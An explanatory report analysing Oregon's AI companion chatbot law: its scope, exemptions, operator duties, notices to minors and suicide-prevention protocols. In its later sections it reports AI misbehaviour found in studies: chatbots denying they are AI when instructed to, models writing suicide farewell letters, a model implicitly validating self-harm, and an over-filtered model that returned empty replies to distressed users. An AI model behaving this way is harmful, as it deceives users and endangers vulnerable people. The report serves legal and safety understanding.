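| California | Can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Used only for listed purposes | Only if the device neither sustains a relationship nor tends to provoke emotional responses |
| Washington | Can sustain a relationship | Used only for listed purposes, and does not both sustain a relationship and tend to provoke emotional responses | Same as California |

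### The exemptions

An exemption matters only for a product that would otherwise meet the definition. Most customer service bots don't need one because they aren't designed to simulate a relationship.

The broadest exemption covers software that operates "solely" for a purpose listed in the law, even if it can converse in ordinary language. The bill as introduced listed customer service, business operations, productivity, information analysis, internal research and technical assistance. The final law added education, financial services, and support for patient or resident care in a facility. Gluck notes that neither California nor Washington has an exemption for patient care.

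Oregon's exemption uses the word "solely," so a second purpose outside the list ends it. New York exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, which can have other uses. Oregon's test also concerns how the software operates, so a company cannot rely only on its advertising. If a court read "solely" strictly, a single chat about a customer's divorce might be enough to lose the exemption. Under a more practical reading, the exemption would depend on what the software is for, and a customer service bot that answers a stray personal remark and then returns to the customer's refund would still qualify.

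Video game software is exempt only if it interacts solely with the features of the game and does not respond to input on unrelated topics, such as mental health or self-harm. Taken literally, the second condition would deny the exemption to a game whose character answers a suicidal message with a crisis line number, a step the Act requires of AI companions. The character would still count as an AI companion only if it met the main definition. California's version exempts bots that "cannot discuss" such topics, so a game is less likely to lose the exemption there for giving a standard referral.

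The third exemption covers a "stand-alone consumer electronic device" that works as a speaker and voice command interface, or as a voice-activated virtual assistant. The introduced bill withheld this exemption from devices with any of four listed capabilities. Almost no device would have qualified, because one of those capabilities was influencing a physical environment, which even a speaker that turns on a lamp does. The February 11 amendment deleted the condition without replacing it, so Oregon's final text can exempt a voice device that behaves like a companion. California and Washington withhold the exemption from devices that sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes this difference between Oregon and Washington.

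### Companion apps, tutors, therapy and games

The law most clearly covers a romantic companion app that remembers the user's day, sends messages asking how they feel and talks with them about their life. Such an app meets every part of the definition, and no exemption applies. A friendship app that works the same way is also an AI companion, because the definition includes platonic relationships.

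A tutoring bot that teaches only algebra is exempt as education software, even if it is friendly and remembers the student's mistakes. Oregon's exemption is broader than Washington's, which covers only narrow, curriculum-based teaching tools that offer no open-ended companionship. In a commentary on California's bill, *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that "study buddy" chatbots, which encourage students and maintain a dialogue with them, could count as companions under that bill. The same product might be exempt in Oregon if everything it did served the student's learning. If it also offered to talk about loneliness or friendships, its operator would have trouble showing that it operated solely for education.

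Therapy apps are harder to classify. They usually remember the user, ask about feelings and discuss personal matters, which meets the three requirements about behavior. The law lists no exemption for mental health care, and its exemption for patient care applies to services "in a facility". A hospital could use that exemption for a chatbot that supports patients on a ward, but a person using a therapy app at home is not in a facility. Whether the law covers a therapy app therefore depends largely on whether the developer designed it to simulate a relationship. An app that guides users through written exercises probably falls outside the definition, but one that gives its therapist a name, a personality and a lasting bond with the user probably falls within it, since "platonic" can describe any relationship that is not romantic or sexual.

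A video game shopkeeper that discusses only swords and prices is exempt. The exemption no longer applies if the studio connects the character to a language model and lets players talk to it about anything. The character would then be an AI companion if the studio had designed it to form a lasting relationship with the player by remembering past sessions and asking emotional questions. A character that forgets the player after each session would still not be covered.

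### Smart speakers and the talking teddy bear

An ordinary smart speaker that plays music and sets timers does not simulate a relationship, and the exemption for voice devices would protect its maker in any case. If the maker added a companion that remembers the household and asks people about their feelings, the speaker would still appear to be exempt in Oregon. The exemption would not cover the same companion in a phone app, because an app is not a stand-alone device, so only people using the app would have the Act's protections.

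It is less clear whether the law covers the talking teddy bear that Prinstein asked senators to imagine. Willamette Week reported that the bill would cover "certain hardware with an AI software component", and a bear that knows a child's name, remembers their conversations and asks why they are sad could meet the whole definition. Its manufacturer could reply that the bear is exempt as a stand-alone consumer device with a speaker that responds to voice commands. A parent suing the company would argue that a toy built for conversation is neither a command interface nor a virtual assistant, and that legislators meant to exempt ordinary smart speakers. If the bear worked only with a phone app, the parent could add that it was not stand-alone.

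The parent's reading fits the Act's purpose better, but the deletion of the condition helps the manufacturer. The bill as introduced could not have exempted a bear that behaved like a companion. By deleting the condition, legislators weakened the protection against the product that had horrified Reynolds, perhaps without noticing.

### ChatGPT and other general-purpose chatbots

The most important dispute about the Act's scope is whether it covers ChatGPT, because one of Reynolds' reasons for the bill was Adam Raine's death after long conversations with ChatGPT.

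The argument that the law covers ChatGPT starts with its features. ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations, ask about a user's feelings and discuss personal problems for months. None of the exemptions fits well, because a chatbot that people use for homework, coding and advice about a breakup does not operate solely for productivity or education. New York exempts tools primarily designed for efficiency or research, but Oregon's legislators chose stricter wording. They had also heard the argument that coverage should not depend on marketing. Jaisimha's slides for senators, *Chatbot Companions*, described a companion as either a chatbot sold as one or the "Companion Features of general purpose Chatbots". On this view, OpenAI designs for companionship when it gives ChatGPT a warm personality and a memory, even if it also designs for other uses. A plaintiff could also argue that the law should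 cover ChatGPT because it was the product in the case that prompted the law.

The case against coverage rests on the opening words of the definition, which limit the Act to products designed to simulate a relationship. OpenAI can argue that it designed ChatGPT to answer questions and complete tasks, and that its memory and friendly manner serve those purposes, even though some users form a relationship with it. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations may also lack unprompted emotional questions, if a court treats follow-up questions as direct responses. The bill's history also supports this reading. The introduced definition would clearly have covered ChatGPT, and legislators replaced it with a much narrower one. Jaisimha spoke before that change, so his slides are better evidence of what supporters wanted than of what the final text means. Baker Botts states that general-purpose assistants fall outside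 the Act, but gives no argument and describes several of the duties wrongly.

The case against coverage is somewhat stronger for ChatGPT in its ordinary form, because a plaintiff has to prove a purpose as well as a set of features. That case weakens as a company adds features that make sense mainly for companionship, such as a character with a life story or check-in messages about how the user is coping. Coverage could therefore differ between two modes of the same app, or change after an update. It is also unclear whether the law covers an ordinary chatbot that a user tells to play a boyfriend, since the user rather than the company supplied the character. The company's liability might depend on whether it built the product to encourage such role-play.

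California's broader definition has raised a similar dispute. A bill analysis from the California Legislature contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini with Replika and Character.AI, which their makers explicitly market as companions. The law firm ZwillGen says the definition is presumably meant to cover most general-purpose language models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* finds it uncertain whether such products are covered. A company that follows the strictest state's rules everywhere may therefore treat its general-purpose chatbot as a companion in Oregon too.

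### Shop bots and the worry about overbreadth

The definition might be so broad that it covers ordinary businesses' chatbots. Troutman Pepper Locke gives the example of a shop's customer service bot. Many such bots recognize returning customers, which could satisfy the memory requirement. They may also ask unprompted questions to improve service and hold a continuing dialogue about purchases. Whether the Act covers the bot could then depend on whether shopping is "personal" and whether the bot's questions concern "emotional topics", and the Act defines neither term.

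The firm also asks how a court would decide what is emotional. If the test depends on the subject, a loan application might count for everyone, because borrowing money is stressful. If it depends on the user, buying clothes might count for a customer who writes about it with many exclamation points. The firm admits that these examples may seem exaggerated. It worries that a plaintiff needs only a plausible argument to survive an early request to dismiss the case, and that a business may then prefer to settle, especially with $1,000 per violation at stake.

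This analysis gives too little weight to the requirement that the product be designed to simulate a human-like relationship or companionship. A bot that remembers a customer's shoe size and asks, unprompted, whether the last pair fitted is not simulating a friendship. It would usually also be exempt as a customer service bot. But what a product was designed to do is a question of fact, so a company might have to hand over documents and pay lawyers to prove that the law doesn't cover its bot.

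Baker Botts gives more realistic examples of products that change over time. A hospital's scheduling bot might start asking patients about their wellbeing, a financial planning bot might ask about life goals, and a human resources assistant might ask new employees how they are adjusting. The exemptions for financial services and business operations should cover the last two as long as they serve only those purposes. The law is more likely to cover the hospital's bot if patients use it at home, because the relevant exemption includes the words "in a facility".

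Gluck, by contrast, calls Oregon's scope narrower and more targeted than California's or Washington's. The two assessments are compatible because Gluck compares Oregon with its neighbors, while Troutman Pepper Locke addresses uncertainty about borderline cases. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026) points to the same uncertainty, finding that both Oregon and Washington struggled to separate companions from customer service bots that remember and personalize. The law firm Manatt, in *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, describes New York's almost identical definition as broad.

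Gluck's argument fits the law's wording better. The design requirement, the three means and the long list of exemptions exclude most business software. It is less clear whether the law covers products that do hold personal conversations, such as therapy apps and general-purpose chatbots, and Troutman Pepper Locke's shopping examples do little to settle that.

### Who counts as an operator

An operator is anyone who controls an AI companion or companion platform, or makes one available in Oregon. A platform is a website, app or other combination of software and hardware through which an AI companion runs and people interact with it. The company does not have to be in Oregon. There is no minimum number of users, so a two-person startup with a free companion app would have the same duties as a large company. By contrast, Gluck and Fryc describe bills in Utah and Nebraska that covered only chatbots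 with at least a million monthly users.

A company that builds the model, the app and the character is clearly the operator. Often, a small company pays to use another company's language model and adds the character, memory and app itself. The small company is an operator because it makes the companion available. The model's developer has a good argument that it is not an operator, since it supplies a general component and does not control the finished companion. A plaintiff might answer that the developer's training largely determines how the companion responds to a suicidal message, and that the developer can change the model or cut off access at any time. The Act does not define "controls", and Gluck expects the word to extend Oregon's scope only slightly beyond California's, which covers only those who make a platform available.

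One product can also have two operators. If a university buys a finished chatbot from a vendor and offers it to students as a friend to talk to, the university makes it available, and the vendor may still control it. Baker Botts warns that companies in the university's position may be caught off guard, because a vendor's update can add memory and emotional questions they never approved. It advises them to check their vendors' products and contracts. The Act does not divide the duties between two operators. Their contract can settle who pays if something goes wrong, but nothing in the Act allows it to cancel either operator's duties to users.

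A messaging service that hosts companions made by other companies may meet the definition of a platform, because people interact with the companions through it. An app store is less likely to meet it, since it distributes the app but does not usually run the conversations. The definition might even cover a hobbyist who publishes a character for others to use on a service where members create their own. Courts may well avoid that result, because the hobbyist cannot change the service's suicide protocol or count its referrals.

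The Act also does not define "user." Washington's law limits the term to people who use a chatbot for personal purposes. In Oregon, an employer that gave its staff a chatbot designed for companionship would have to rely on the exemption for business operations, and it might not qualify.

### How companies have tried to shape definitions

TechNet took part in the bargaining over Oregon's bill, but the amendments list only Reynolds as the requester, so they don't show whether TechNet or someone else proposed changing "or" to "and". The change helped TechNet's members by excluding any product that lacks one of the three means. In California, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association had opposed a stricter draft of SB 243 that included regular outside audits, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis.

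In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska that closely resembled Oregon's but added exceptions. All except Georgia's excluded chatbots housed within another service, an exception Oregon's law does not have. Transformer reported that this exclusion could exempt popular chatbots from companies such as Google and Meta, which can build them into their existing products. The six bills also restricted lawsuits by users and limited when a company had to apply the rules for minors.

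Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and one of its representatives suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a March 18 hearing. A month earlier, Gluck and Fryc had grouped these three bills together because each combined a definition based on public access with extensive exclusions, including one for features embedded in other products.

The similar wording suggests someone coordinated the bills, but does not show who wrote them. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, told Transformer that lobbyists commonly supply whole bills and then use other groups to make the bills appear to have local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen any model bill, but said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed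 individual provisions with lawmakers. Google and the bills' sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions about the company's role.

OpenAI proposed its own ballot initiative on children's use of chatbots. It later partnered with Common Sense Media, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

These efforts have had mixed results. By September 2026, all of the six states except Arizona had companion chatbot laws, according to the survey by Tobey and colleagues. Nebraska's law came from a different bill from the one Google had supported. Hawaii passed the bill on which Google had suggested changes, but its law is the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business chatbots or other narrow uses.

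## Notices that the user is talking to software

The operator of an AI companion must give users a general notice only if a reasonable person would believe the companion was human. Under the final text from the Oregon Legislature, the notice must be "clear and conspicuous", appear on the platform, and indicate that the output is artificially generated. Minors receive further notices regardless of what a reasonable person would believe.

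### The notice to all users

Because the test concerns a reasonable person, one user's mistake does not trigger the duty. Evidence that many users made the same mistake would help show that it was reasonable. California's trigger is similar but applies when a reasonable person would be "misled", which suggests that something about the product is deceptive. Oregon's wording more clearly covers an innocent mistake.

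The Act does not say when or how often operators must show the notice. A notice that a user dismissed at sign-up is hardly conspicuous months later, though an operator might argue that showing it once is enough. A permanent line beside the chat window would avoid this problem. A sentence deep in the terms of service would probably not be enough, because few users would see it. The Act does not define "clear and conspicuous", so courts will have to decide less obvious cases.

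The rule is slightly circular. Operators have to label a companion as software only if a reasonable person would take it for a human, and a prominent label makes that unlikely. An operator that shows one has therefore either met the duty or never had it. An operator that leaves the label off would need a judge to agree that the companion was obviously software. Since labels cost little, most operators have good reason to show one to every user.

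The bill as introduced in the Oregon Legislature required a notice on the platform and another before every response, with no such trigger. The Washington Legislature instead required a notice to everyone at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues.

| Law | Notice to all users | Notices to minors |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, as introduced | On the platform and before every response | Disclosure, and a break reminder every hour |
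| Oregon, final | On the platform, if a reasonable person would believe the companion was human | Disclosure in every case, and a break reminder every three hours |
| California, SB 243 | If the product would mislead a reasonable person | A break reminder every three hours |
| Washington | At the start and every three hours | At the start and every hour, with no break reminder |
| New York | At least every three hours | Same as for adults |

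### Applying the reasonable-person test

Someone who downloads an app with "AI" in its name will normally know that they are talking to software, so its operator probably doesn't have to notify adults. People often recognize a chatbot even without a name like that. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot about politics, and at least 98% of those who saw no label still knew that it was AI.

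The app's name is less helpful to someone who never sees it, such as a person who follows a social media link straight into a chat with a character that describes itself as a nurse in Portland. The need for a notice would be even clearer on a dating service that mixed AI characters with human members, because its users expect to meet people.

A realistic voice does not by itself trigger the duty to give notice. A user who opens a companion app and presses the call button knows that software will answer, however human it sounds. If the companion phones the user without warning, a reasonable person might well take the caller for a human. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) points out that a phone call may offer no screen for a notice. A written notice in an app that the person isn't looking at would hardly be conspicuous, but the operator could have the companion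 say at the start of the call that it is software. That spoken notice should count as being on the platform, since a platform can include hardware as well as software.

The hardest case is a user who has seen the label but has come to doubt it. *RealityTest*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes companion users as starting out aware that they are talking to AI, but says this awareness "may fade". One user's fading awareness would not trigger Oregon's notice requirement if a reasonable person would still believe the label. The operator's position is weaker if the companion contradicts the label, for example by claiming that the company shows it only for legal reasons, because a reasonable person who had spent months with that companion might believe the companion.

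Washington requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companions from claiming to be human to anyone, but Oregon's ban on such claims protects only minors. An adult in Oregon can ask a companion whether it is human, but the answer may not be reliable. *RealityTest* (2026) put direct questions such as "Are you a bot?" to 17 text models and six speech models. The text models disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, and the speech models in 10% to 57%. A single instruction to hide the fact reduced the rate below 30% even for the best models. Many people would also not ask so directly. *RealityTest* gave 784 people ambiguous conversations and told them to find out whether the other party was human, and only 31% of their responses were direct questions.

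Mistaking a companion for a human is probably uncommon, though. In a survey of 503 British adults for the same study, 62.6% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or AI. But about 90% of the experiences they reported involved customer service, which Oregon's Act exempts. Of the study's 356 reports from the survey and Reddit, seven concerned companions or therapy. People who never discovered they were talking to software could not report it, so these figures may miss the most successful deceptions.

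### Notices to minors

An operator that knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor must give two more notices, even if nobody could mistake the companion for a human. First, the companion must disclose that its output is artificially generated. Second, at least once every three hours of interaction, it must give a clear and conspicuous reminder to take a break and repeat that the output is artificial. The operator of an app with "AI" in its name might therefore have to give both notices to a 16-year-old but none to an adult.

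The Act sets no time for the initial disclosure. The natural time is the start of the first conversation, or as soon as the operator has reason to believe that an existing user is a minor. The wording requires the companion to make the disclosure, whereas the general notice only has to appear on the platform. A banner above the chat may therefore not be enough for a minor, and a message in the conversation would be safer.

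The bill as introduced required hourly break reminders, but the final interval matches California's. Washington requires an hourly notice to minors, but the notice only has to state that the chatbot is artificial. Because the states' intervals differ, Gluck expects that some companies may give hourly notices to all users instead of sorting them by age.

Oregon's Act requires neither a pause nor a limit on daily use, so a teenager can read the reminder, dismiss it and carry on.

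### How to count three hours

The Act does not specify how to count "every three hours of interaction". Suppose a 16-year-old talks to an AI companion from 4 to 6 p.m. and again from 8 to 10 p.m. If the operator keeps a running total, the teenager reaches three hours at 9 p.m. and gets one reminder. If the count restarts with each session, neither session reaches three hours and no reminder is due. The hourly rule in the introduced bill would have required reminders under either method.

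Oregon's wording favors a running total because it refers only to hours of interaction, while California's law refers to "continuing" interactions and Washington's to "continuous interaction" with minors. But restarting the count after a break would better fit the reminder's purpose, since a teenager who has just spent two hours away from the companion has already taken a break. A running total with no end date also produces odd results, because someone who chatted for ten minutes a day would be told to take a break every 18 days, perhaps in the first minute of a conversation.

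An operator that restarts the count must also decide when a session ends. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on an AI platform, treated 30 minutes of inactivity as the end of a session and repeated the analysis with 60 and 90 minutes. If the 16-year-old's dinner break lasted only 45 minutes, the 30-minute rule would still divide the evening into two sessions with no reminder, while the 60-minute rule would make it one session with one reminder. Gluck notes that it is also unclear in California how long a pause must be to reset the count.

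A running total is safer for an operator because it reminds the user at least once every three hours of interaction, which satisfies both readings. It should also cover the whole platform, because a teenager who spends two hours with each of two characters has used the platform for four hours. The method of counting could matter in court if each missed reminder counts as a separate violation.

### Effects on trust and closeness

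Experiments suggest that a notice changes little when people already know they are talking to AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, a chatbot tried to persuade participants to support a policy. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no label, a prominent AI label, or the same label with an explanation of the chatbot's persuasive purpose and its instructions. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI label. Almost 98% of those who saw the label remembered it, but it did not meaningfully change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

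Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do had a much larger effect. It roughly halved the rise in support, to 6.3 points, and people rated the conversation as more manipulative. The closest equivalent for a companion might be a notice that the company designed it to keep users talking, if that were true. Oregon doesn't require one. The experiment involved short political conversations with adults, so it is only indirect evidence about companions.

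A notice seems to matter more when it corrects a false belief. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues studied 334 students in Germany who exchanged personal answers with an unseen partner for 15 minutes. They told some students the partner was human and others that it was AI. The partner's answers were all written in advance, some by people and some by a language model.

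Afterwards, the students chose one of nine pictures of overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the partner. The average was 4.17 for those who believed the partner was human and 3.72 for those who believed it was AI. The second group also wrote shorter answers. They still felt about one point closer to the partner at the end than at the beginning, compared with 1.2 points in the other group. Believing that the partner was AI therefore weakened the new attachment slightly but did not prevent it.

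These two experiments give some support to Oregon's rule for adults, which requires a notice only where they are likely to mistake the software for a person. They are less useful for judging the notices to minors, because neither experiment included anyone under 18 or followed a relationship over weeks.

A chatbot's own statements may affect users differently from a label beside the conversation. *CompanionSim* (2026) asked Americans to rate simulated companion chats. Participants found chatbots less likable when they gave disclaimers or referred to their own artificial nature, and had less cognitive trust in them, meaning confidence in their competence and reliability. Such statements are closer than a label to what Oregon requires for minors, but the participants had no attachment to the companions in the chats they rated.

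### Effects on time spent

None of these experiments tested whether a break reminder makes a teenager stop talking to a companion chatbot. The nearest evidence comes from TikTok, which tested a prompt that appeared after teenagers had used the app for 60 minutes in a day. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents described in OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). The documents also show that TikTok judged the tool by whether media coverage of it improved public trust, not by whether teenagers spent less time on the app.

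Oregon's reminder will appear after three hours, compared with one hour for TikTok's prompt. Average use in the TikTok test was well under three hours a day. If teenagers spend similar amounts of time with companion chatbots and the count restarts every day, only unusually heavy users would see the reminder.

Gambling research is more encouraging. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 studies of on-screen messages that interrupted play. The messages changed gambling behavior by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, at least in the short term. A later review, *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, examined nine studies of generic messages and found mixed results. Several found no benefit, and in one, some messages were followed by more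 gambling.

The interruption may matter more than the wording of the notice. Bjørseth and colleagues note that New Zealand requires gambling machines to interrupt play at least every 30 minutes. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes an experiment in which 280 people had to wait briefly each time they tried to open an app and could then decide not to open it. They opened the apps 57% less often over six weeks. In another study, smartwatch prompts reduced screen time at first, but the effect shrank within two weeks. Oregon's reminder resembles the smartwatch prompts more than the enforced wait, although an operator could add a pause.

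A companion's design can also counteract the reminder. In the field experiment on the AI platform, giving the chatbot a relational persona increased the total time people spent with it by about 11%. The products and users differed too much to compare this figure directly with TikTok's 1%. Still, a single message every three hours may have little effect on a product that holds users' attention with every reply.

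### The risk to isolated users

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, argue in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminders could do harm. UW-Milwaukee summarizes the paper in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. The researchers dispute supporters' assumption that people will become less attached if they remember that the chatbot is not human. They say people in relationships with chatbots already know this and become attached anyway.

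The researchers add that many people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge or tease them. Confiding tends to increase closeness, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it was meant to weaken. It may also make someone with nobody else to talk to feel lonelier, by telling them that their one source of support is not a person. Interviewed by Higley (2026) in *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo called this a "bittersweet paradox", in which users take comfort from a companion and are sad that it is artificial. In extreme cases, the researchers warn, a reminder could prompt suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. One young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message.

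The argument for reminders is that a single notice is easy to forget during a long, emotional relationship. An opinion article in Undark (2025), published before the two researchers' paper, called for frequent reminders during conversations that the chatbot is AI and that there are limits to what it can do. There is also some evidence against the claim that reminders increase attachment. Students in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment wrote less and felt less close when they believed their partner was AI. But that study excluded people with mental health problems, who may be among those most at risk of distress. The warning about harm is plausible, but it is based on research about attachment and loneliness, not on a trial of reminders.

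Gausen and colleagues propose a compromise in which a chatbot always says it is AI when a user sincerely asks. This would let people enjoy role-play without repeated interruptions, and without a constant label that they stop noticing. It would not help users who never think to ask, or prompt anyone to take a break.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's objection applies less to Oregon than to New York and Washington, which require recurring reminders for adults. Oregon requires them only for minors, and half of the message is advice to take a break, which need not make anyone feel alone. Operators can also word Oregon's reminder more gently, because it only has to explain that the output is artificially generated, while New York's must state that the companion cannot feel human emotion.

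The two researchers accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts, and want studies of when to send or withhold them. Oregon's Act has no exception for distressing conversations, so the reminder is still due if a teenager is describing suicidal thoughts when the three hours run out. But three hours is the longest permitted interval, so an operator can send the reminder earlier, during a calmer part of the conversation. To do this well, its software would have to recognize that a conversation was becoming distressing before the time ran out.

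## Detecting suicidal messages and blocking encouragement

An operator may not let anyone in Oregon use an AI companion unless the operator has a protocol for suicidal and self-harm messages. The protocol must use "evidence-based methods" to detect messages that express ideation or intent. It must also prevent the companion from giving users content that "encourages" suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. These requirements cover users of every age. The operator must publish the protocol, and the companion must refer a user who expresses such thoughts to a crisis line.

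The bill as introduced also required the protocol to interrupt the conversation immediately. The final text dropped that requirement, so the companion can keep talking after giving the referral.

The Act does not define self-harm, so it is unclear whether a message about an eating disorder counts as self-harm in Oregon. Washington's law defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, with or without intent to die, and requires protocols to cover eating disorders.

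### Whether one failed conversation breaks the law

If a companion misses a suicidal message or tells a user that death would be a relief, an operator with a carefully tested protocol would argue that it has still complied, because the Act forbids access only "unless the operator has a protocol". Legislators could have required a result here, as they did elsewhere in the Act. For minors, for example, the operator "shall cause" the companion to disclose that its output is artificial. No detector catches every suicidal message, so a rule that punished every miss would come close to banning companions.

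The user would answer that the Act requires a protocol "that prevents" encouraging content, and that the operator's protocol did not prevent it. Several of the duties to minors require only "reasonable measures", but legislators left that qualification out of this duty. The user's argument is weaker for a missed message, because the Act requires only evidence-based methods for detection, and a sound method can still miss some cases.

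Washington's law is clearer because it requires operators to maintain and implement a protocol, so a company that writes a good protocol and ignores it breaks the law. According to Gluck's comparison, Washington also requires "reasonable methods" of detection and "reasonable measures" against harmful content, which suggests that a careful company is not liable for every failure. Oregon's text doesn't use the word "implement," though a commentary on LexBlog treats the duty to implement a protocol as common to both states. A judge is unlikely to read Oregon's "has" so literally that an operator could leave its protocol unused, since an unused protocol doesn't prevent anything.

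A court could reasonably treat one failure as evidence about the protocol without treating it as a violation in itself. A single missed hint would be weak evidence, but if a companion explicitly encouraged suicide for weeks, it would be hard to believe that the protocol worked. The operator's reading is also risky for operators. If the duty is to have an adequate protocol before allowing access, a company without one breaks the law by offering the companion to anyone in Oregon, including users who never mention suicide.

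### What counts as encouragement

The bill as introduced would have required operators to prevent content that "could cause" suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. For a vulnerable user, that might include a poem about grief or a companion's refusal to continue a romance, and an operator could hardly predict which replies would do so. The final version uses "encourages", which depends on what the reply conveys. Because software has no intent in the legal sense, a court would probably ask how a reasonable person in the user's position would understand the words.

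The rule covers encouraging suicidal ideation as well as suicidal acts, so a reply can break it without urging the user to do anything. This matters most when a chatbot agrees sympathetically with a user. Agreeing that the user's family would be better off without them endorses the suicidal thought, whereas replying "that sounds unbearable" acknowledges the user's pain.

Some replies fall between these two. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for its chatbot model Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, describes one kind. The model tended to validate self-harm implicitly by acknowledging that it can relieve difficult emotions, but only in replies that also discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support. Anthropic still considered the statements undesirable and changed its app's instructions to reduce them. In Oregon, an operator could argue that such a reply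 discourages self-harm when read as a whole. That argument would be weaker if a companion repeated the validating part night after night.

The Act has no exception for fiction. A story in which a character dies by suicide does not normally encourage suicide "in the user", and people write such stories for good reasons, including bereavement. Role-play with a companion is different because the user is usually one of the characters, so a companion that plays the user's lover and invites the user to die with it is addressing a real person.

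A request for help with a farewell letter is harder to classify. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit lab that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of 77 versions of leading models. InternetUA's *Провал захисту ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of Axios's reporting on the evaluation, describes chatbots that agreed to write such letters. Some replies gave a crisis line's contact details but still carried out the harmful request. In Oregon, the referral would not excuse the letter, because the Act requires operators both to give a referral and to prevent encouragement. An operator could still argue that the companion had only assisted the user, without encouraging suicide.

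The same distinction affects factual questions. A companion that explains how common suicide is, or what the warning signs are, does not encourage it. A neutral answer about methods could help someone carry out a plan without encouraging them. Washington's protocols must guard against content "describing how to commit self-harm", and Oregon's Act has no equivalent. The "could cause" wording would have covered answers about methods more easily. A plaintiff could still argue that giving practical information to someone who has just expressed suicidal intent amounts to approval. On that view, the same answer could be lawful for a student writing an essay and unlawful for a user in crisis, so the operator's ability to block encouragement would depend on how well it detects the crisis.

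### How detection works

Detection usually starts with a classifier, a small AI model trained on labeled examples to estimate how likely a message is to express suicidal thoughts. The software responds to any message that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also flags more people who are not. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of such rare conversations.

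In *Protecting the well-being of our users*, Anthropic describes a classifier that scans conversations in its consumer app. When it flags a conversation, the app displays a banner with crisis services. The classifier also flags stories centered on suicide, and the company's published protocol also covers users who want to help someone else. Both go beyond Oregon's requirement to detect the user's own suicidal ideation or intent.

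A single message is often ambiguous. "My sister is taking the dog on Friday" could be about a vacation, but it is more worrying if the user wrote last week that nobody would need them after Friday. A classifier that reads only the latest message cannot connect the two. A companion app already stores facts from earlier chats, so its operator could also store warning signs for the classifier to use, though those records would be very sensitive.

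When the signs are unclear, the companion can ask the user about suicidal thoughts. Clinicians use short sets of screening questions that researchers have checked against fuller assessments. The Columbia protocol, for example, starts with whether the person has wished to be dead and moves on to suicidal thoughts, intent and plans. The answers can separate suicidal thoughts from intent much better than guesswork. But researchers validated these questions mainly with people answering clinicians or medical questionnaires, and someone may answer differently when asked by a character they consider a partner.

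Human reviewers can also read flagged conversations, which the Act neither requires nor forbids. Review costs money, takes time and exposes private disclosures to strangers. Experts also disagree with one another. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated simulated conversations, and pairs of clinicians chose the same level of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time. Across the risks they rated, most disagreements were between neighboring levels, such as high and imminent. Clinicians working with OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a chatbot's reply was acceptable.

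To block encouragement, an operator also has to control what the companion writes. It can train the model, add instructions or screen each reply before the user sees it. A poorly aimed filter can leave people without help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5 through an API, the connection that lets other companies' software send messages to the model. The model returned an empty reply, with no referral, in 7.5% of tests. This happened in 34.2% of conversations in which the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. The researchers could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service that connected them to the model.

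### Why most alarms can be false

Few conversations include suicidal messages, so even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. In a hypothetical example, a companion service handles 1,000,000 conversations, 0.15% of which involve suicidal thoughts. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Suicidal thoughts | No suicidal thoughts | Total |
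|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| All conversations | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the flags are correct (1,350 of 11,335). If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations instead of 1%, about 57% would be correct. If the error rate stayed at 1% but suicidal thoughts were ten times as common, which is possible on a service that people join to talk about their feelings, about 58% would be correct.

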